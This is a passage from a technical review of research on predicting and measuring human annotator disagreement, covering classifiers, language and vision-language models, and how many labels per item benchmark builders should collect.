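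Classifiers capture some disagreement. In *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025), a model's average entropy rose with the number of pathologists who dissented. This is compatible with the modest correlations elsewhere, because an average can rise steadily even if predictions for individual cases are poor.

Training on disagreement labels can make a model much better at predicting human uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.785 between predicted and human uncertainty for a model trained this way. Without any annotator labels, the best version reached 0.523 and a simpler one reached 0.356.

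A classifier's uncertainty also matches annotator disagreement more closely when it learns from all the labels. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared the same kind of classifier trained on majority labels and on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. On 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement, soft labels raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy from 0.353 to 0.493. On the 3,113 sentence pairs that Choi also studied, the correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.284.

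The direct method's advantage depends on what it is compared with. The classifiers in the retinal experiment were trained on the distribution of doctors' grades, which made them a stronger baseline than a model trained on one answer per item. Comparisons with an ordinary model's confidence, including CrowdVerge's, therefore probably exaggerate the benefit of predicting disagreement directly. Adjusting a classifier's probabilities after training may also improve its estimates of disagreement. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a response to Raghu and colleagues, proposes a method for doing this and reports much more reliable estimates on medical images.

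*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) shows the clearest limit on the finding. It used 27,665 social media posts, each checked for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. Some of its models predicted each annotator's label separately and used the variance of those predictions as the disagreement score. These scores matched real disagreement better than the confidence of a model trained on majority labels. A model trained to predict disagreement directly had a correlation of 0.47, about the same as the models that predicted each annotator's label.

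On these posts, then, learning from individual labels seems to have mattered more than skipping the step of predicting them.

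## Language and vision-language models as predictors of human disagreement

The training text of a large language model includes many arguments about what is offensive, funny or helpful, so the model may be able to predict how people will split on a new item without training on that item's dataset. Researchers use large models to predict disagreement in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
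|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for shares | The item, the annotators' instructions and a request for the percentage who will choose an answer | A percentage | Nothing ties the number to real annotators |
| Repeated sampling | The same question several times, with some randomness in the replies | The share of replies that give each answer | Many models repeat one answer even when people are split |
| Comparing models | The same question for several different models | The share of models that give each answer | Models can have the same blind spot, and weak ones add noise |
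| Fine-tuning | Training items that each have labels from several people | A predicted share for each new item | The labels are expensive, and the result may not transfer |

### Asking for shares and sampling answers

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* compares the first two methods on five yes/no tasks. One task is to detect hate speech in social media posts, three are to detect positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and the fifth is to choose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. Every item had labels from at least four people. The researchers gave the models the published annotation guidelines and told them to consider that people might read a text differently.

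For the first method, the researchers asked a model what percentage of annotators would say yes. For the second, they asked for the most likely label in each of ten runs and counted the answers.

They scored the predictions in two ways. The first was the correlation between the predicted and actual variance of the labels, which is p(1 − p) if p is the share of people who say yes. This shows whether a model can find the contested items. The second was the average gap between the predicted and actual p, which shows whether the model gets the split right. A model needs to do well on both, because a prediction of 20% for an item with a true share of 80% has exactly the right variance but the wrong majority answer.

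Asking for the share gave the better correlation in 95% of 120 matched comparisons and the smaller gap in 92.5%. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label.

The prompt accounts for some of this result. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of people will say yes. If it is asked for the most likely label, it should answer yes all ten times, which looks like unanimity. A fairer test of sampling would ask the model to answer as one randomly chosen annotator would.

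### Training for reasoning

The study's main finding concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts math or programming problems and earns a reward when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. The researchers paired DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller reasoning models each with a conventional model built on the same base and tuned to produce responses that people rate highly. The pairs ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

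For each task, the researchers tested 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which a third to a half of the annotators had disagreed with the majority. On the contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in only 9 of the 50 matched comparisons.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers told the conventional models to reason step by step before answering, their predictions for contested items improved in 70% of comparisons. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference in either direction.

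The researchers looked for an explanation by reading 40 hate speech posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. R1's responses tended to apply the guidelines literally, as if every annotator would do the same, while V3's more often discussed how people with different backgrounds might react. For example, R1 did not treat "the left" as a protected group, while V3's response was that people on the left might find a post about them offensive. The researchers suggest that training on problems with a single right answer encourages R1's approach.

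V3 also predicted more disagreement than R1 in 87.5% of these cases. This matters because any model that predicts a lot of disagreement will score better on the contested items, even if it can't tell which items are contested. The table averages the published results over the five tasks, using prompts without worked examples. For the prompted models, it also averages over the five sizes.

| Method | Correlation with human variance, random items | Average gap, random items | Average gap, contested items |
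|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, direct answer | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Conventional models, step by step | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning models | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Small fine-tuned model (DeBERTa) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always predicting 50% | none | – | at most 0.17 |

A program that always predicts 50% is off by at most 0.17 on the contested items, because the true share for those items is between one third and two thirds. Its average error on them would be lower than that of every group of prompted models, but it could not identify which items are contested.

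On the random items, the reasoning models did about as well as the conventional ones on both measures. The study provides good evidence that reasoning models give one-sided predictions for items that divide people, but weak evidence that they are worse than conventional models at recognizing those items. The clearest exception is the chatbot task, where the reasoning models were significantly worse even on random items.

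Four of the five reasoning models also never went through this reinforcement learning. Their developers trained them to imitate R1's output, so for those four the study measures behavior copied from R1.

Adding five examples to the prompt, each with the split of human labels, improved predictions on hate speech in 80% of comparisons but worsened them in every comparison on the chatbot task. Larger models were generally better at predicting disagreement, but size helped more with predicting the majority label.

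### Fine-tuning on annotators' answers

The small fine-tuned models in the study, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, were trained on only 1,250 to 2,000 items per task. DeBERTa's predictions of variance correlated at 0.55 with the variance in human annotations for hate speech. The best of the 30 prompted setups reached 0.46, and this comparison favors prompting because the best setup was picked after testing. DeBERTa was also ahead on all three emotion tasks.

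It failed on the chatbot task, with a correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best prompted setup. A few thousand labels therefore usually improve predictions more than a much larger model does. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the large models, so their study can't separate the value of the labels from the limits of prompting.

Teams that build such systems can compare them in a series of shared tasks called Learning With Disagreements. The 2023 edition, part of the SemEval competition for language technology, scored systems on how well they predicted the majority label and the share of annotators who chose each label. The 2025 edition added the task of predicting each annotator's answer. The shared tasks use different datasets from the reasoning study, so their scores can't be compared with that study's.

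### Comparing several models

Singh and Pakrashi found that image classifiers are often unanimous where people are divided. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, asked a similar question about language models and texts. They took 14 published political science studies, picked one yes/no question from each, such as whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive language, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models released between May 2024 and April 2026 labeled every text, as did the three researchers, who worked independently with the same written instructions as the models.

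The measure of disagreement among the models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is the chance that two random draws from the models' answers differ. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, model disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they split. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

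The true relationship may be stronger, because three people are a small sample. If 20% of all readers would dissent on a text, three random readers would still be unanimous 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), so some of the "unanimous" texts must be contested. But a difference between averages doesn't measure how often a panel of models would misjudge a single text.

The pattern also held for people who had no part in designing the study. For two of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited specialists to label the ten texts that had divided the models most and the ten that had divided them least. The specialists agreed with one another 60% of the time on the most divisive texts and 93% on the least divisive. Disagreement among 165 crowd workers, who labeled 20 texts from each of the 14 studies, was 0.38 on the texts that divided the models most and 0.24 on those that divided them least.

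Because many researchers have only one model to work with, Nakamura and colleagues tested seven open models separately, first with 64 versions of the prompt and then with ten repeated runs of the same prompt. The table's prompt columns use the same 2p(1 − p) measure for the seven studies with higher human agreement. The other columns give the percentage of texts in all 14 studies whose label changed at least once.

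| Model | Prompt versions, people agree | Prompt versions, people split | Repeated runs, people agree | Repeated runs, people split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
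| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 11.9% | 15.0% |

Mistral 7B, the oldest model, was the exception to the general pattern. Its labels often changed when the prompt did, but slightly less often on texts that people disagreed about, so its instability reflected its own limits more than ambiguity in the texts.

Repeated sampling was informative for only the first three models in the table. Gemma 3 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for 98% of the texts on which people split. Changing the prompt was more useful because it revealed borderline texts even for models that rarely changed their answer when the prompt stayed the same.

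Nakamura and colleagues also tried to predict disagreement from the texts themselves. Their regression compared texts only within the same study and used six features: length, rare words, hedging words such as "perhaps", pronouns with several possible referents, negation, and errors such as misspellings. Only length had a statistically significant effect on human disagreement, and people disagreed more about longer texts. None of the six features had a significant effect on disagreement among the models.

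The researchers suspect that ambiguity depends on how a text relates to the question. One of the 14 questions was whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. People may disagree about a speech that describes a threat to a country's survival without mentioning security, even if the wording is plain. Counting rare words or negations would not detect this ambiguity, but a language model given both the text and the instructions at least has the information needed to do so.

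Better instructions can also remove some of the disagreement. In one study, agreement rose among the three human annotators, and between them and most of the newer models, after researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

### Recognizing ambiguous visual questions

For visual questions, most recent work tests whether models notice ambiguity, which is only one of the reasons that people disagree.

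Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, assembled 5,500 questions and marked every region of the picture that each question could refer to. A question is ambiguous if it could refer to more than one region, such as "What is the cleaning product?" when the photograph shows both window cleaner and dish soap. Of these questions, 2,437 are ambiguous.

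Four vision-language models were tested with five prompts each on judging whether questions were ambiguous. GPT-4o scored highest, at 69.6%, when told to think step by step. Calling every question unambiguous would score about 56%. InternVL2, which has 76 billion parameters, never scored above 56.7%.

A question's wording gives some clues to whether it is ambiguous. Plural nouns appear in 23.8% of the unambiguous questions but only 4.7% of the ambiguous ones, since "What color are the kites?" covers every kite, while "What color is the kite?" doesn't say which one is meant. Unambiguous questions also begin with "how many" more often, but people often disagree about large counts, so a question with a clear focus can still get different answers.

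Focus ambiguity is rare among real questions with split answers. Chen and colleagues checked 4,440 questions from VQA and VizWiz that had at least two answers with some support, and found it in 165 (3.7%). A perfect detector of focus ambiguity would miss nearly all the disagreement in that sample. The 5,500 questions in the dataset are so evenly balanced between ambiguous and unambiguous because annotators wrote or selected most of the ambiguous ones for it.

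*AQuA* tests whether models respond appropriately to ambiguity. It has 3,600 test questions about pictures, 900 of each of four kinds. The first kind is clear. The second contains a vague word such as "this", but the picture makes its meaning obvious. The third has two or three possible meanings, and the model should cover them all. The fourth has so many possible meanings that the model should ask what the user means. GPT-5 chose the expected response for 22.9% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 27.4%.

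These totals make the models look worse than they are. The scoring treats directly answering a clear question and directly answering a question in which "this" has an obvious referent as different strategies, although the people who checked the categories could treat them as one. If the scoring also combined them, a model that always answered directly would get 50%.

The other two kinds of question are more informative. GPT-5 covered the possible meanings in 0.3% of the cases that called for it, and asked for clarification in 0.8% of the cases that called for that. Explicit instructions on when to use each strategy raised these figures only to 10.7% and 4.8%.

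A model with 3 billion parameters did far better after training on AQuA, scoring 82.2% and 86.3%. But when three people chose a strategy for 50 questions of each of these kinds, their majority choice matched the expected strategy on only 32 of the 50 (64%). The trained model therefore follows the dataset's rules more closely than people do, so its scores don't measure how well it predicts people's responses.

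Models may detect more ambiguity than is apparent from their answers. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models with about 8 billion parameters each. Without special instructions, the models almost never asked for clarification. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-VL, at the end of the prompt. The classifier told ambiguous questions from clear ones with 77.2% accuracy on one dataset and 93.8% on AQuA, where guessing would score 50%.

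Some of that accuracy may come from how the questions were worded. AQuA excludes vague words like "this" from its plainly clear questions, so a classifier could do well by recognizing those words. Still, the result fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that, for retinal photographs, a network's internal features contained more information about disagreement than its final outputs.

### Uncertainty about VizWiz questions

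Wang and colleagues tested whether nine vision-language models were less certain when the image had a problem, the question had a problem, or the two didn't match than they were on clean cases. Their VizWiz test sets contained 572 questions in total.

Semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning, was one of the best measures. The table shows its ROC-AUC for two of the models, where 0.5 is chance.

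| Model | Image problems | Question problems | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

For some models, the length of the answer alone works better than these measures. For Gemma 4 12B, length separates image problems from clean cases with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model declined to answer 71% of the questions with bad photographs and 3% of the clean ones, and a refusal is longer than an answer like "can". After the researchers controlled for length, the best measure based on sampled answers scored 0.67 on image problems for this model and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores for detecting problems with the question stayed higher, at 0.72 or more for all nine models.

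Response length is a poor guide to disagreement, because ten annotators may all reply "unanswerable" to the same unreadable photograph. It is still a legitimate warning sign, since a refusal is often the right response to such a photograph.

Semantic entropy also fails to predict disagreements that are only about wording. On a separate set of VizWiz questions whose answers differed only in this way, the models' uncertainty scores were no better than chance (0.42 to 0.51). A measure based on meaning should ignore wording, which is useful for finding real differences of opinion, but this makes semantic entropy a poor predictor of disagreement under exact string matching.

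### Untested on newer models

The newest model in the reasoning study is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, so it is unclear whether reasoning models released in 2026 still give one-sided predictions for contested items. Nakamura and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 but asked them only for labels, not for the share of people who would choose each one. Wang and colleagues included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B but tested whether the models' uncertainty could flag problem questions, not whether it matched the split of human answers. The results on focus ambiguity and AQuA are for older models, up to GPT-4o and GPT-5.

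None of these studies repeats the original task of predicting how ten VQA annotators will split from a question and its photograph. A current vision-language model could list the likely answers with a percentage for each, and researchers could test whether the entropy of those percentages predicts disagreement better than the 2018 linear regression, which achieved a correlation of 0.63. A fair test would need newly collected answers, since the model may have been trained on VQA's public files.

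## How many answers to collect, and for which questions

The VQA dataset contains ten paid answers to every question, and most of them are redundant when annotators agree. Gurari and Grauman found agreement on 244,159 of the questions they studied, and estimated that the redundant answers to those questions cost about $11,719 and took about 230 forty-hour weeks of work. They counted eight of the ten answers to each question as redundant, one as useful and one as possibly careless.

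A disagreement predictor could reduce this cost by assigning more annotators to the questions most likely to divide them. Researchers have built two such systems for visual questions, both designed to find every answer that people would give. A benchmark builder who wants to compare models may need to spend the same budget differently.

### One answer or five

Gurari and Grauman used the CrowdVerge random forest to rank a batch of questions by predicted disagreement. They then collected five answers for each question at the top of the list and one for each of the rest. The budget determined how many questions got five.

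Gurari and Grauman measured success by the number of distinct valid answers captured across the batch. An answer was valid if at least two of the ten original annotators had given it, a rule meant to exclude careless replies. They simulated the collection by drawing at random from the ten recorded answers, without using new annotators.

The table shows how many valid answers this procedure captures on average for different splits, if it never draws the same annotator twice.

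| Split of ten answers | Valid answers | Captured with one draw | Captured with five draws | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 7–3 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 0.92 |
| 4–3–3 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.81 | 1.81 |
| ten different answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last four splits all count as disagreement under the nine-of-ten rule, but extra answers help much more with some than with others. They don't help at all with the question about the woman's blurry head, which received ten different answers. Such questions are rare, but even a perfect predictor of disagreement would not always show where extra answers are useful.

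In Gurari and Grauman's experiments, the forest's ranking needed 21% fewer answers than a random ranking to capture 70% of the valid answers on VQA. Users of the original VizWiz phone service received an average of 3.3 answers per question. The forest's ranking matched the coverage that a random ranking achieves at that average with 23% fewer answers on VQA and 14% fewer on VizWiz. Ranking by an answering model's confidence also beat the random ranking, but by less.

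On VQA, the 23% saving amounts to 92,180 answers out of about 401,000. Reaching this coverage requires collecting five answers for about 58% of the questions under a random ranking, and for about 39% under the forest's ranking. Gurari and Grauman estimate that this saves about $1,800 and more than 11 forty-hour weeks, assuming each answer costs $0.02 and takes 18 seconds. At the $0.006 per answer that VQA's builders paid, the saving would be about $550.

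The VizWiz result is less certain because it comes from only 299 questions, where a 14% saving is about 140 answers. Gurari and Grauman attribute the smaller saving to the much smaller training set. The high base rate of disagreement probably also reduces the saving, because it leaves few questions that need only one answer.

The simulation also overstates the coverage that new annotators would provide, because it draws from the same ten answers used to decide which answers are valid. Suppose 10% of people would give a certain answer. There is a 26% chance that at least two of ten annotators give it. If exactly two do, five draws from those ten answers will include it 78% of the time, but five new annotators would produce it only 41% of the time. Coverage is overstated for the random ranking as well, so the percentage savings may be more reliable than the coverage figures.

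### From one to ten answers

A question with two likely answers may not need five annotators, while one with eight likely answers needs more than five. Yang and colleagues therefore used their predictions of answer entropy to choose how many answers to collect for each question, from one to ten.

Their system first needs the expected number of distinct answers from a given number of annotators. If seven people answer "yes" to a question and three answer "no", 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs of people include both answers. Two annotators chosen at random therefore give both answers with probability 21/45, or about 0.47, and the expected number of distinct answers is about 1.47.

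For any split, the expected number of distinct answers from m annotators is

E(m) = Σ [1 − C(10 − nᵢ, m) / C(10, m)]

Here nᵢ is the number of people who gave answer i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that none of the m annotators gave answer i. For the seven-three split, the second annotator adds 0.47 distinct answers, the third adds 0.23, the fourth 0.13, the fifth 0.08 and the sixth 0.05.

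The system matches each question's predicted entropy to a split and looks up these expected values. It then solves an integer program, an optimization problem whose solution must consist of whole numbers:

maximize Σ Eₖ(mₖ), subject to Σ mₖ ≤ B

where mₖ is the number of answers to collect for question k, between one and ten, and B is the total budget. An annotator never adds more to a question than the one before did, so there is a simpler way to get the same result. Give every question one answer, then keep giving the next answer to whichever question has the most to gain.

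Unlike Gurari and Grauman, Yang and colleagues counted every distinct answer, even if only one person had given it. This reverses the priority of some questions. If the system predicted that everyone would explain the woman's blurry head differently, it would collect all ten answers, because each new annotator should add a distinct one. Typing variants and careless replies also count as distinct answers.

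In simulations on VizWiz and 2,000 VQA questions, this method usually captured more distinct answers than the two-level CrowdVerge plan for the same budget, especially at low budgets. On VQA, it did about as well as CrowdVerge or slightly worse at budgets of 6,000 to 8,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that most of the distinct answers had already been found at that point, so errors in the predicted entropy sent annotators to the wrong questions.

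Small errors can matter a lot at that stage. Ten answers split seven to three have an entropy of 0.88 bits, and eight matching answers plus two one-off answers have 0.92. The sixth annotator adds an average of 0.05 distinct answers in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The system's typical error is about 0.76 bits at best, so it often can't tell these cases apart.

The comparison also gave the new method an advantage because Yang and colleagues had CrowdVerge choose between one and ten answers rather than one and five, which made CrowdVerge waste more annotators on questions with only two or three distinct answers. They selected the 2,000 VQA questions to cover all levels of entropy evenly, so the results don't show how much the new method would save on VQA as a whole.

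### The risk of single-answer labels

If a question gets only one answer because a model predicted agreement, the data can't show that the prediction was wrong, because there are no other answers to compare it with.

For example, the CrowdVerge forest could easily predict agreement on the question about how many people can fit in the two buses, which would then get only one answer. Four of the ten recorded answers are "100", so there is a 60% chance that the stored label would be something else, such as "200" or "lot". A benchmark using that label would mark "100" wrong, and its file would have no record that annotators disagree.

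These errors are concentrated where the predictor is weak, such as on counting questions that require guessing a capacity. If a builder later trained a new predictor on the same data and treated every question with only one collected answer as one where annotators agree, the new predictor would learn the old one's mistakes.

Zhang and Çöltekin also recommend more annotators for texts likely to divide people and fewer for texts with strong consensus. But their models tended to underestimate disagreement on polarized texts, so using the models' predictions to assign annotators would give those texts too few.

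*ACT as Human* (2025) tests a related method in which a language model labels the data, a model flags likely mistakes, and people check the flagged labels. In one experiment, people could check only as many labels as were wrong. The model missed some errors, so on all six datasets, classifiers trained on the data were slightly less accurate than they could have been. A 10% buffer of extra checks nearly closed the gap on four datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

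To measure how many errors remain among the questions that looked safe, the builder picks some single-answer questions at random, whatever their predicted scores, and collects nine more answers for each. Extra checks on suspicious questions can catch more errors, but they don't measure how many remain among the rest.

On VQA, the forest-based plan would leave about 75,000 questions with one answer each. Checking 500 of them would take 4,500 more answers, about 5% of the 92,180 the plan saves. If annotators disagreed on 100 of the 500, the estimated rate of missed disagreement would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Roughly 12,000 to 18,000 contested questions would then have only one answer.

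The builder could use this estimate to decide whether one answer is enough. A separate sample for each common question opening, such as "how many", would show where the predictor fails, although 50 questions per opening would give a margin of error of about 11 points. The builder could also train a better predictor on the checked questions. The sample would not identify contested questions outside it, so their labels would remain unreliable.

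Collecting a second answer for every question would give some information about each one, but it would require many more answers. The 75,000 second answers would use up about four fifths of the saving, and they would still miss a seven-three split more than half the time.

### The case for one label per question

Most benchmark builders want to know which of two models is better, not to capture every answer. With a fixed budget, they can either label more items or collect more labels per item.

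Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that if the budget is large enough, one label per item is best for comparing the accuracy of two yes/no classifiers. They define an item's correct label as the one a majority of all possible crowd workers would choose, and assume each worker is more likely than not to choose it.

Label errors shrink the measured difference between the classifiers. If q is the chance that a label is correct and ε is the true difference in accuracy, the expected difference on the test set is (2q − 1)ε when label errors are independent of the classifiers' errors. Suppose q is 0.8 and ε is 5 points. With one label per item, the expected difference is 3 points. A majority vote of three workers raises q to 0.896, which increases the expected difference by 32%, to about 4 points. But three labels per item leave a third as many items, which increases the random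 error by about 73% (a factor of √3), more than enough to cancel the gain from the majority vote.

The proof applies only to large budgets. For smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and single labels were consistently best. However, they also found that a majority vote can be better if label errors systematically favor the worse classifier, if voting improves the labels mainly where this helps the better classifier, or if unlabeled items are expensive.

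Visual questions don't meet all of these conditions. Adding items takes work because someone has to write each new question. The answers are also open-ended, so the most common one may fall short of a majority, as when 40% of people said "100" for the buses.

Some experimental evidence supports collecting only one label per item in tasks beyond yes/no questions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

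### Why the metric changes the answer

One label per item works for measuring accuracy because accuracy depends only on whether a model's answer matches the most common human answer. If a benchmark instead tests whether a model reproduces the split of human opinion, one label per item gives very little information about that split.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested this trade-off by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted statistical distributions to human labels for toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive texts and tweets about jobs. "Model A" draws its responses from the same distribution as the human responses, so it is as good as a model can be. "Model B" adds some random noise. Both models and the simulated annotators give K responses to each of N items. The simulation then measures how often the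 benchmark shows that A is better.

To see why the metric matters, suppose 80% of people call a comment toxic. A also labels it toxic 80% of the time. If 30% of B's responses are noise that favors neither label, B labels it toxic 71% of the time.

- With one response each, A matches the human label 68% of the time and B 63%, so accuracy can separate them if there are enough comments.
- With 100 responses each, the majority answer is almost certainly "toxic" for people and for both models. Accuracy then shows no difference at all.
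- A metric that compares the shares of each answer would still detect the gap between 80% and 71%, and it detects the gap more reliably with 100 responses than with one.

One such metric, total variation, adds up the differences between the human and model shares for each possible answer. The table shows how often A scored better than B in simulations based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings and 20% noise.

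| Raters per comment | Comments | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

For accuracy, every increase in the number of raters made the result worse. Ties probably explain why the figure falls below 50%, since two models often get the same number of comments right when there are only ten. For total variation, the smallest and largest numbers of raters worked well, and the numbers in between did worse. With one rater, the two metrics contain the same information, so they have the same success rate.

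Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the work for Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that majority-vote accuracy benefits more from extra items than from extra raters, and that measuring the range of opinion requires more raters, often over ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the builder chooses the right balance of items and raters.

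The 1,000-rating figure needs some caution because B is noisy on every item in the simulation, so a few items can be enough to detect the noise. For the chatbot safety data, total variation detected the 30% noise with only 500 ratings at 80 raters per conversation, which covers about six conversations. For one set of job tweets, the smallest successful budget was 250 ratings at 240 per tweet, which covers a single tweet. A real model may be excellent on most conversations and fail only on those about medicine, for example, and a test with six conversations would probably miss this.

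The best number of raters also depends on the statistical method. The figure of 80 comes from a significance test, which measures how easily chance could produce the observed difference. When Pandita and colleagues instead minimized the width of the confidence interval around the difference, the best number for the same data and metric was seven. They have not tested the recommendations on newly collected ratings because that would have been too expensive.

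An earlier study from the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found a similar split between metrics for numerical ratings. One metric compared the average size of two models' errors, and the other counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings. Extra raters were more useful for the first metric, because every change in an item's average rating changes the score. Extra items were more useful for the second, because a more precise rating can leave the winner on an item unchanged. For example, if model A has an error of 0.10 and model B has 0.12, A still wins if a more precise rating changes its error to 0.11.

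The amounts required can be large. With 1,000 items, the average-error metric needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference.

### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat each rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, the same annotators usually rate many items, and some are consistently stricter than others.

Suppose K annotators each rate all N items. The variance of the overall average rating is then

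a/K + b/N + c/(NK)

where a measures how much annotators differ in strictness, b measures how much items differ, and c covers everything else. Adding items does nothing to reduce the first term. If all ten annotators happen to be strict, they will be just as strict on the next thousand items. With new annotators for every item, the first term would be a/(NK), and strict and lenient people would balance out as the number of items grew.

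Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect with DICES, the chatbot safety dataset from the earlier simulations. All 123 of its annotators rated all 350 conversations. They resampled the real ratings in two ways, either keeping the same group of annotators for every conversation or drawing a new group for each one. They added noise to 30% of model B's responses.

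The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, with the best number of raters at that budget.

| Metric | New group for each conversation | Same group throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between label shares | 1,000 ratings, 40 raters | 1,000 ratings, 100 raters |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 raters | 5,000 ratings, 40 raters |

For the average gap, the best design changed from 25 conversations with 40 raters each to 10 conversations with 100 raters each. The best number of raters per conversation may be higher than 100, because that was the largest number tested.

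When accuracy was the metric, the best number of answers per question stayed at 40, but the evidence became weaker. With 20% noise and the same group throughout, accuracy did not show the difference at any budget up to 50,000 ratings, whereas 2,500 ratings were enough when the metric was the average gap.

The toxicity dataset's annotators had worked in batches of 20 comments, and it also needed larger budgets when the simulation kept each batch's annotators together. The smallest sufficient budget for accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, still with one rater per comment. For the average gap, it rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20.

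The finding that 40 raters per conversation is best for accuracy on DICES conflicts with *Forest vs Tree*, which found that one rater per conversation and 1,000 ratings were enough. Shared annotators can't explain the conflict, since 40 was still best when each conversation had a new group. The two studies generated ratings and added noise differently. A builder should therefore treat any specific number as a product of the simulation, and preferably run a simulation based on a pilot sample from the planned benchmark.

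### Giving contested questions more annotators

All of these comparisons use the same number of raters for every item. CrowdVerge varies the number, but Gurari and Grauman tested it only on finding distinct answers. Whether predicted disagreement can help a builder compare models more reliably is still untested.

In theory, assigning more annotators to contested questions could help when the goal is to measure how opinion divides. If a share p of people would answer yes, the variance of the share observed among K annotators is p(1 − p)/K. For a fixed budget, the total variance over all questions is lowest when the number of annotators for each question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This square root is 0.5 for a question that divides people evenly and 0.3 for one with a 90–10 split, so the evenly divided question should get about 1.7 times as many annotators.

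That is much less than the five-to-one ratio in CrowdVerge. Collecting five times as many answers for a question that divides people evenly would be right only if the questions in the other group had about 99% agreement, and the forest's predictions are not accurate enough to identify such questions reliably. A builder who wants to measure the split could still use the predictor but make the group sizes closer, such as eight annotators for questions with likely disagreement and five for those with likely agreement. Five answers per question would also be enough to expose many of the predictor's mistakes in the second group.

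## When a majority answer is a valid label

Collecting more answers shows more precisely how annotators split, but it doesn't settle which answer a benchmark should treat as correct. The majority answer is a valid label if it captures what the question was meant to find out. Whether it does depends on why the other annotators answered differently, and researchers disagree about how much of this variation is error.

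### Disagreement as error

The traditional view is that each item has one correct label, and that disagreement means some annotators missed it. Dataset builders who hold this view train their annotators, clarify the instructions, and ask an adjudicator to settle disputed items.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting several labels per item can largely fix careless mistakes, and that pilot studies can largely fix unclear guidelines. They accept that some disagreement is legitimate, such as over whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably answer no, but some pedants and regulators have argued for yes. Bowman and Dahl think the simplest remedy is to find and discard such items.

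The best argument against majority labels on contested items is that they can make a model's score misleading. Suppose 60% of people give the majority answer on each item. People who answer honestly will score 60% on average, while a model that has learned to predict the majority answer could score 100%. The model would look superhuman without understanding the sentences any better than people do.

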